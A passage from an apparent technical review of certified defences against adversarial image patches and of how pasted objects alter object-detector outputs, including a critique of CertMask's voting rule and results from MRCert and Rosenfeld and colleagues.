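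For larger patches, the vision transformer's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% at 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% at 112 × 112, a quarter of the image. Several small patches are harder to defend against than a single large one. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one 2% patch and 45.8% for two 1% patches, because certifying against two patches requires correct predictions under every combination of four masks.

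*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) appears to report the highest recent certified accuracies. For 1%, 2% and 3% patches, these are 72.2%, 69.8% and 68.5% with ResNet, and 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% with a vision transformer. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

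The theorems prove that six masks fully cover the patch, but this doesn't prove that the vote is safe. By the paper's formula, the setting for 2% patches uses 1,176 masks. If a patch fools the network under all 1,170 masks that leave some of it visible, the correct class appears exactly six times and wins. If the patch fails under one of those masks, the correct class appears seven times and the defence returns the wrong majority. A slightly weaker patch can therefore succeed where a stronger one fails. The masks are also smaller than PatchCleanser's and are applied one at a time, which makes correct predictions easier to obtain. Until someone proves the voting rule, these figures should be treated as claimed rather than guaranteed accuracy.

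These certificates are also limited to clean test pictures, but in use a picture may already contain a patch. Earlier masking defences cannot certify such a picture if the patch has changed the network's prediction, because covering the patch restores the original class and the predictions then disagree. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by testing combinations of up to four masks.

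In the MRCert study, MRCert's certified accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures was 57.8% for 16-pixel patches and 39.5% for 32-pixel patches, compared with 63.5% and 53.4% for PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser. But on pictures where a real patch had already fooled the network, MRCert returned and certified the correct class for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches, while PatchCURE certified none. Both defences used a vision transformer, so the figures may differ for convolutional networks.

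### Natural objects pasted into scenes

Image content can change a network's response to other parts of a picture without being optimised to do so. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs, pasted them into other photographs and ran object detectors on the results. In one living room, the detector often missed a pasted elephant, and in one position labelled it a chair. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book in some versions, and relabelled a chair as a couch, although the elephant did not overlap these objects.

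Brown and colleagues, however, had expected detectors to identify a toaster patch as a toaster without the patch affecting other parts of the picture.

To measure how common these effects are, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of 5 pixels. They matched each original detection with one of the same class in the altered picture and averaged the overlap between the matched boxes, where 1 means nothing changed. The table shows the share of positions where this average fell below a given level.

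| Positions counted | Below 0.5 | Below 0.95 | Below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| At most 20% of any original object covered | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| No original object covered | 4.5% | 9% | 22.4% |

Large changes were therefore mostly due to occlusion. Without overlap, they occurred at about one position in 22. The much higher figures in the last column include very small shifts of a box, which may not matter in practice.

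Copying an object to another place in the same photograph had similar effects, so unfamiliar combinations such as elephants and living rooms cannot explain everything. In one example, a detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". This suggests that the detectors use surrounding objects as context. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) examines the same question by masking the surrounding objects and comparing the detector's performance on the masked and complete pictures.

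In one experiment on the influence of surroundings, the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged, but also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box corrected it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog", although the cat's pixels stayed the same. Pixels outside the box can therefore affect the label, but this is a single picture, and noise is unlike any natural background. The change also does not establish an interaction between the cat and the noise, since the noise could have added the same evidence for "dog" without the cat.

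Detectors can also produce distant effects in a way that ordinary classifiers can't, because they usually propose many overlapping boxes and then delete those that overlap a more confident one. If a pasted object hides object A, a box for object B that A's box had suppressed can reappear, and B's box may suppress a third box further away. The final detections can then change far from the pasted object even if the network's scores there have not.

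These results therefore do not measure how often a classifier's regions interact. The four-image test could measure this if it used a pasted natural object instead of the patch and took the classifier's logits as the output. A natural object has not been optimised to produce extreme evidence, so the result would be more informative about ordinary photographs. The test would still need a control for the artificial edge around the object, such as a grey shape with the same outline.
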